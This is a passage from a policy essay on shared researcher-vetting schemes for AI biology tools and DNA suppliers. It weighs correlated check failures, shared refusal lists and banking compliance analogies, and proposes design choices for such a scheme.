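Two checks are independent if an impostor who fools one is no more or less likely to fool the other. The 0.25 per cent figure is correct only if the checks are independent. In general, the share of impostors who pass both checks is 5 per cent multiplied by the chance that the second check passes an impostor who passed the first. If the DNA supplier copies the AI company's approval, that chance is 100 per cent, and 5 per cent of impostors pass both stages, even though the supplier's file shows a second approval.

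Checks can fail on the same cases even when the people making them don't copy each other. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, asked 27 students at two universities to write the same program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately, and in 1984 the researchers ran every program on a million test cases. Each program was right more than 99 per cent of the time. If they had failed independently at the rates observed, two or more would have failed on the same case about 126 times, but this happened 1,255 times. About half the faults turned up in two or more programs, and four students made the same mistake in comparing angles.

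The result from the 1984 student programs shows that working separately isn't enough to make errors independent, because some problems are hard for everyone. A good forgery of a real university's letter is probably one of those problems, and two companies that hire the same identity vendor will share that vendor's weaknesses. The student programs can't show how often two vetting teams would make the same mistake.

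Shared blind spots can greatly increase the share of impostors who pass two checks in a row. Suppose 4 per cent of impostors have documents good enough to fool every check, and the rest pass just often enough that each check lets through 5 per cent of impostors overall. About 4 per cent then pass both checks, 16 times as many as if the checks were independent. Shared blind spots also make it less useful for impostors to try several companies, because those who fail at one tend to fail at the next. In this example, about 8.9 per cent get into at least one of five companies, compared with 22.6 per cent if the checks are independent.

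People may also take less care when they know that someone else is checking. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards to nuclear plants could make the plants less secure. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, lists Sagan's three reasons: one flaw can defeat several guards at once, guards may leave the work to one another, and feeling safe may encourage risk-taking. A computer simulation supported two of the three. Bunn replied in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job* that these arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought, and that more guards might still bring a substantial benefit. Likewise, a DNA supplier's check on Lena is worth keeping if the supplier looks at something the AI company didn't.

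The supplier is well placed to do that. As IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* explains, a DNA order shows both what the customer wants and who the customer is, while an AI company sees only the questions that come before the order. But an impostor can avoid the second check by finding a supplier that doesn't make one. ARI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) cites expert estimates that 20 per cent of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened. He may also avoid the first check by downloading a free design tool. If he can do both, he faces no check, and the calculation no longer describes his chances.

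Sharing sales records would help DNA suppliers catch buyers who evade screening by splitting an order into fragments. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns of this tactic and recommends that suppliers examine a customer's orders together. But a supplier can't do that alone if the buyer orders each fragment from a different company.

### Genuine researchers on a shared refusal list

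Shared refusals keep impostors out, but they also spread mistakes about genuine researchers. Suppose a check wrongly refuses 2 per cent of genuine researchers, and 10,000 of them apply along with 10 impostors. The shared list will contain about 200 genuine researchers and nine or ten impostors, so more than 95 per cent of the people on it will be there by mistake. If five organisations ran independent checks instead, almost no genuine researcher would be refused by all five, whereas the shared list would lead all five to refuse all 200.

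Hiring gives some evidence of how this works. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied 156 employers that screened job applicants with the same company's software. Among people who applied for ten positions, the software recommended rejecting 4 per cent from all ten, more than chance would explain. Applicants would each need to make 25 applications to bring the share rejected everywhere below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. An earlier study of 83,000 applications to large American firms found rejections close to what independent decisions would produce.

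The software used a different model for many of the jobs, and every applicant who applied for everything would have been recommended by at least one model. Someone on a single refusal list would have no such alternative. However, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) doubts that shared screening raises the risk of some people being shut out everywhere, and considers the loss of information a more serious objection. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a group can make worse decisions overall by sharing one algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the alternative for each member alone. That is a reason for Lena's project description to have several readers, since one may notice a danger the others missed.

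Feldman and colleagues propose a narrower list. An AI company would add people whose access it had revoked for misuse, after a human review, so a lab that merely lacked the right paperwork wouldn't be on it. That should greatly reduce the number of innocent people listed, but the proposal leaves appeals to whoever runs the scheme. A researcher whose stolen password led to the misuse would need a way to get off the list at every company at once.

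### The case against the analogy

Banks check customers because the law requires it, but most tool providers have no such duty. ARI reports that the United States has no universal screening requirement for DNA suppliers and no formal oversight of their screening. Gounder makes the same complaint about AI, noting that Anthropic acted voluntarily in its five cases. A voluntary scheme would therefore attract careful companies, and impostors would first try the careless ones that hadn't joined.

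But the legal duty also caused much of the banks' rechecking. Tool providers can agree on what counts as a good enough check without worrying that a supervisor will disagree. That freedom doesn't bring in the careless companies, so the objection stands unless governments set a minimum standard. There is support for one. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reported that in June 2026 researchers, security experts and former White House officials signed a letter calling for mandatory screening and record-keeping for synthetic DNA.

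American rules on dangerous pathogens may offer a closer precedent than banking. As Feldman and colleagues describe it, the Federal Select Agent Program lists the regulated organisms and identifies people legally barred from handling them. Labs must register and name a responsible official. The Department of Justice assesses the risk posed by each person, and the lab decides who gets access. One public body does the background check once, and the lab still judges the work. The programme covers physical materials in registered labs, which are much easier to count than accounts on a website.

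A second objection is that a bank can estimate its loss from fraud, while the harm from an engineered pathogen may have no practical limit. In the re-verification formula, a large enough loss justifies any number of extra checks, so the banks' lesson that repetition is wasteful wouldn't apply. But the formula also includes the chance that an extra check catches something, and a second look at the same passport scan catches almost nothing. The objection therefore supports adding new kinds of evidence at the second check, but it doesn't require Lena to send her passport to everyone.

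Developers may do better to withhold the most dangerous material than to vet researchers for access to it. *BioTIER* recommends that developers remove one class of content from the training data and have models refuse it to almost everyone, while opening another class to verified scientists whose institutions oversee them. Vetting would then matter only for the second class, where a mistake should do less damage.

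*BioTIER* notes that purpose is also harder to verify than identity, and Feldman and colleagues admit that no access system fully solves the problem of a genuine employee who means harm. Banks have the same difficulty and deal with it mainly by monitoring payments. Feldman and colleagues would similarly monitor the outputs of biological models. Sequences resembling a flu virus would be expected from someone who had declared a flu vaccine project, but would prompt a review if the declared subject was mitochondrial genomes.

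This reply works for a model that runs on the company's own servers, but not for software that Lena runs on her own computer. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) suggests a stricter arrangement for sensitive data, in which approved people sign agreements tied to particular projects and work inside a controlled system that records their use. That would suit a few dangerous datasets better than everyday tools.

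The banking analogy is weakest when a government sets up a front institution. Feldman and colleagues answer that banks have learned to find the people behind complicated ownership. But banks can find the Linds' aunt behind a Luxembourg company by tracing shares, whereas a state could run a real laboratory with real staff and published papers, and vetting would find nothing false in its record.

### Design choices and the evidence for them

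The choices for a shared scheme rest on evidence of very different strength:

| Choice | What banks' experience shows | What is inference |
|---|---|---|
| Share identity and affiliation, and leave purpose to each provider | Swift's registry kept to facts and lasted. Invidem did too, and closed | Purpose varies between tools at least as much as risk varies between banks |
| Show the method, date and checker for each fact | Indian institutions can exclude weak records because the identifier marks them | Providers would use the extra detail to recheck less |
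| State in a contract who answers for each fact | Banks recheck when they must answer for others' errors | A contract could replace the supervisor and the reliance rule |
| Let the researcher choose who sees the record, and let the university cancel it | Swift's members control access, but supervisors watch them | A university can do part of a supervisor's job |
| Keep the platform small | Singapore's banks stopped because of cost | A market of a few thousand labs can't support an Invidem |
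| Make a different check at the DNA stage | Nothing directly | The calculation above, and common errors in Knight and Leveson's experiment |
| Share confirmed misuse, with appeals, and keep ordinary refusals off the list | Singapore's banks exchange warnings separately from customer files | Evidence from hiring software |

The contract is the hardest of these to write. An identity company could reasonably promise that it compared a face with a passport, and accept a capped penalty if it hadn't. A university could promise that Lena works there. Neither could afford to accept liability for what she does later, so the provider that grants access would have to keep it, as the correspondent bank does in Swift's registry.

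The scheme also needs someone to run it. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which discusses giving cyber defenders early access to AI models, allows either the developer or a third party to do the vetting. A third party would make it easier for rivals to join, and the Geneva organisation that already reviews requests for data from the *Science* paper shows that scientists will accept one, at least on a small scale. *Asymmetry by Design* also suggests that approvals should need renewing or should end when the stated use is finished. Lena's approval could last until her vaccine project ends, while her identity check remained valid for her next one.

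The cheapest way to start would be for two or three AI companies to accept the same identity check and count how often they repeat it. As with the banks, the scheme would save nothing if each lab used two of the companies and the companies rechecked half the records. If each lab used three, it would save nothing once the companies rechecked two-thirds. Within a year the companies would know whether the scheme was saving anything, and they could publish the count at almost no cost.
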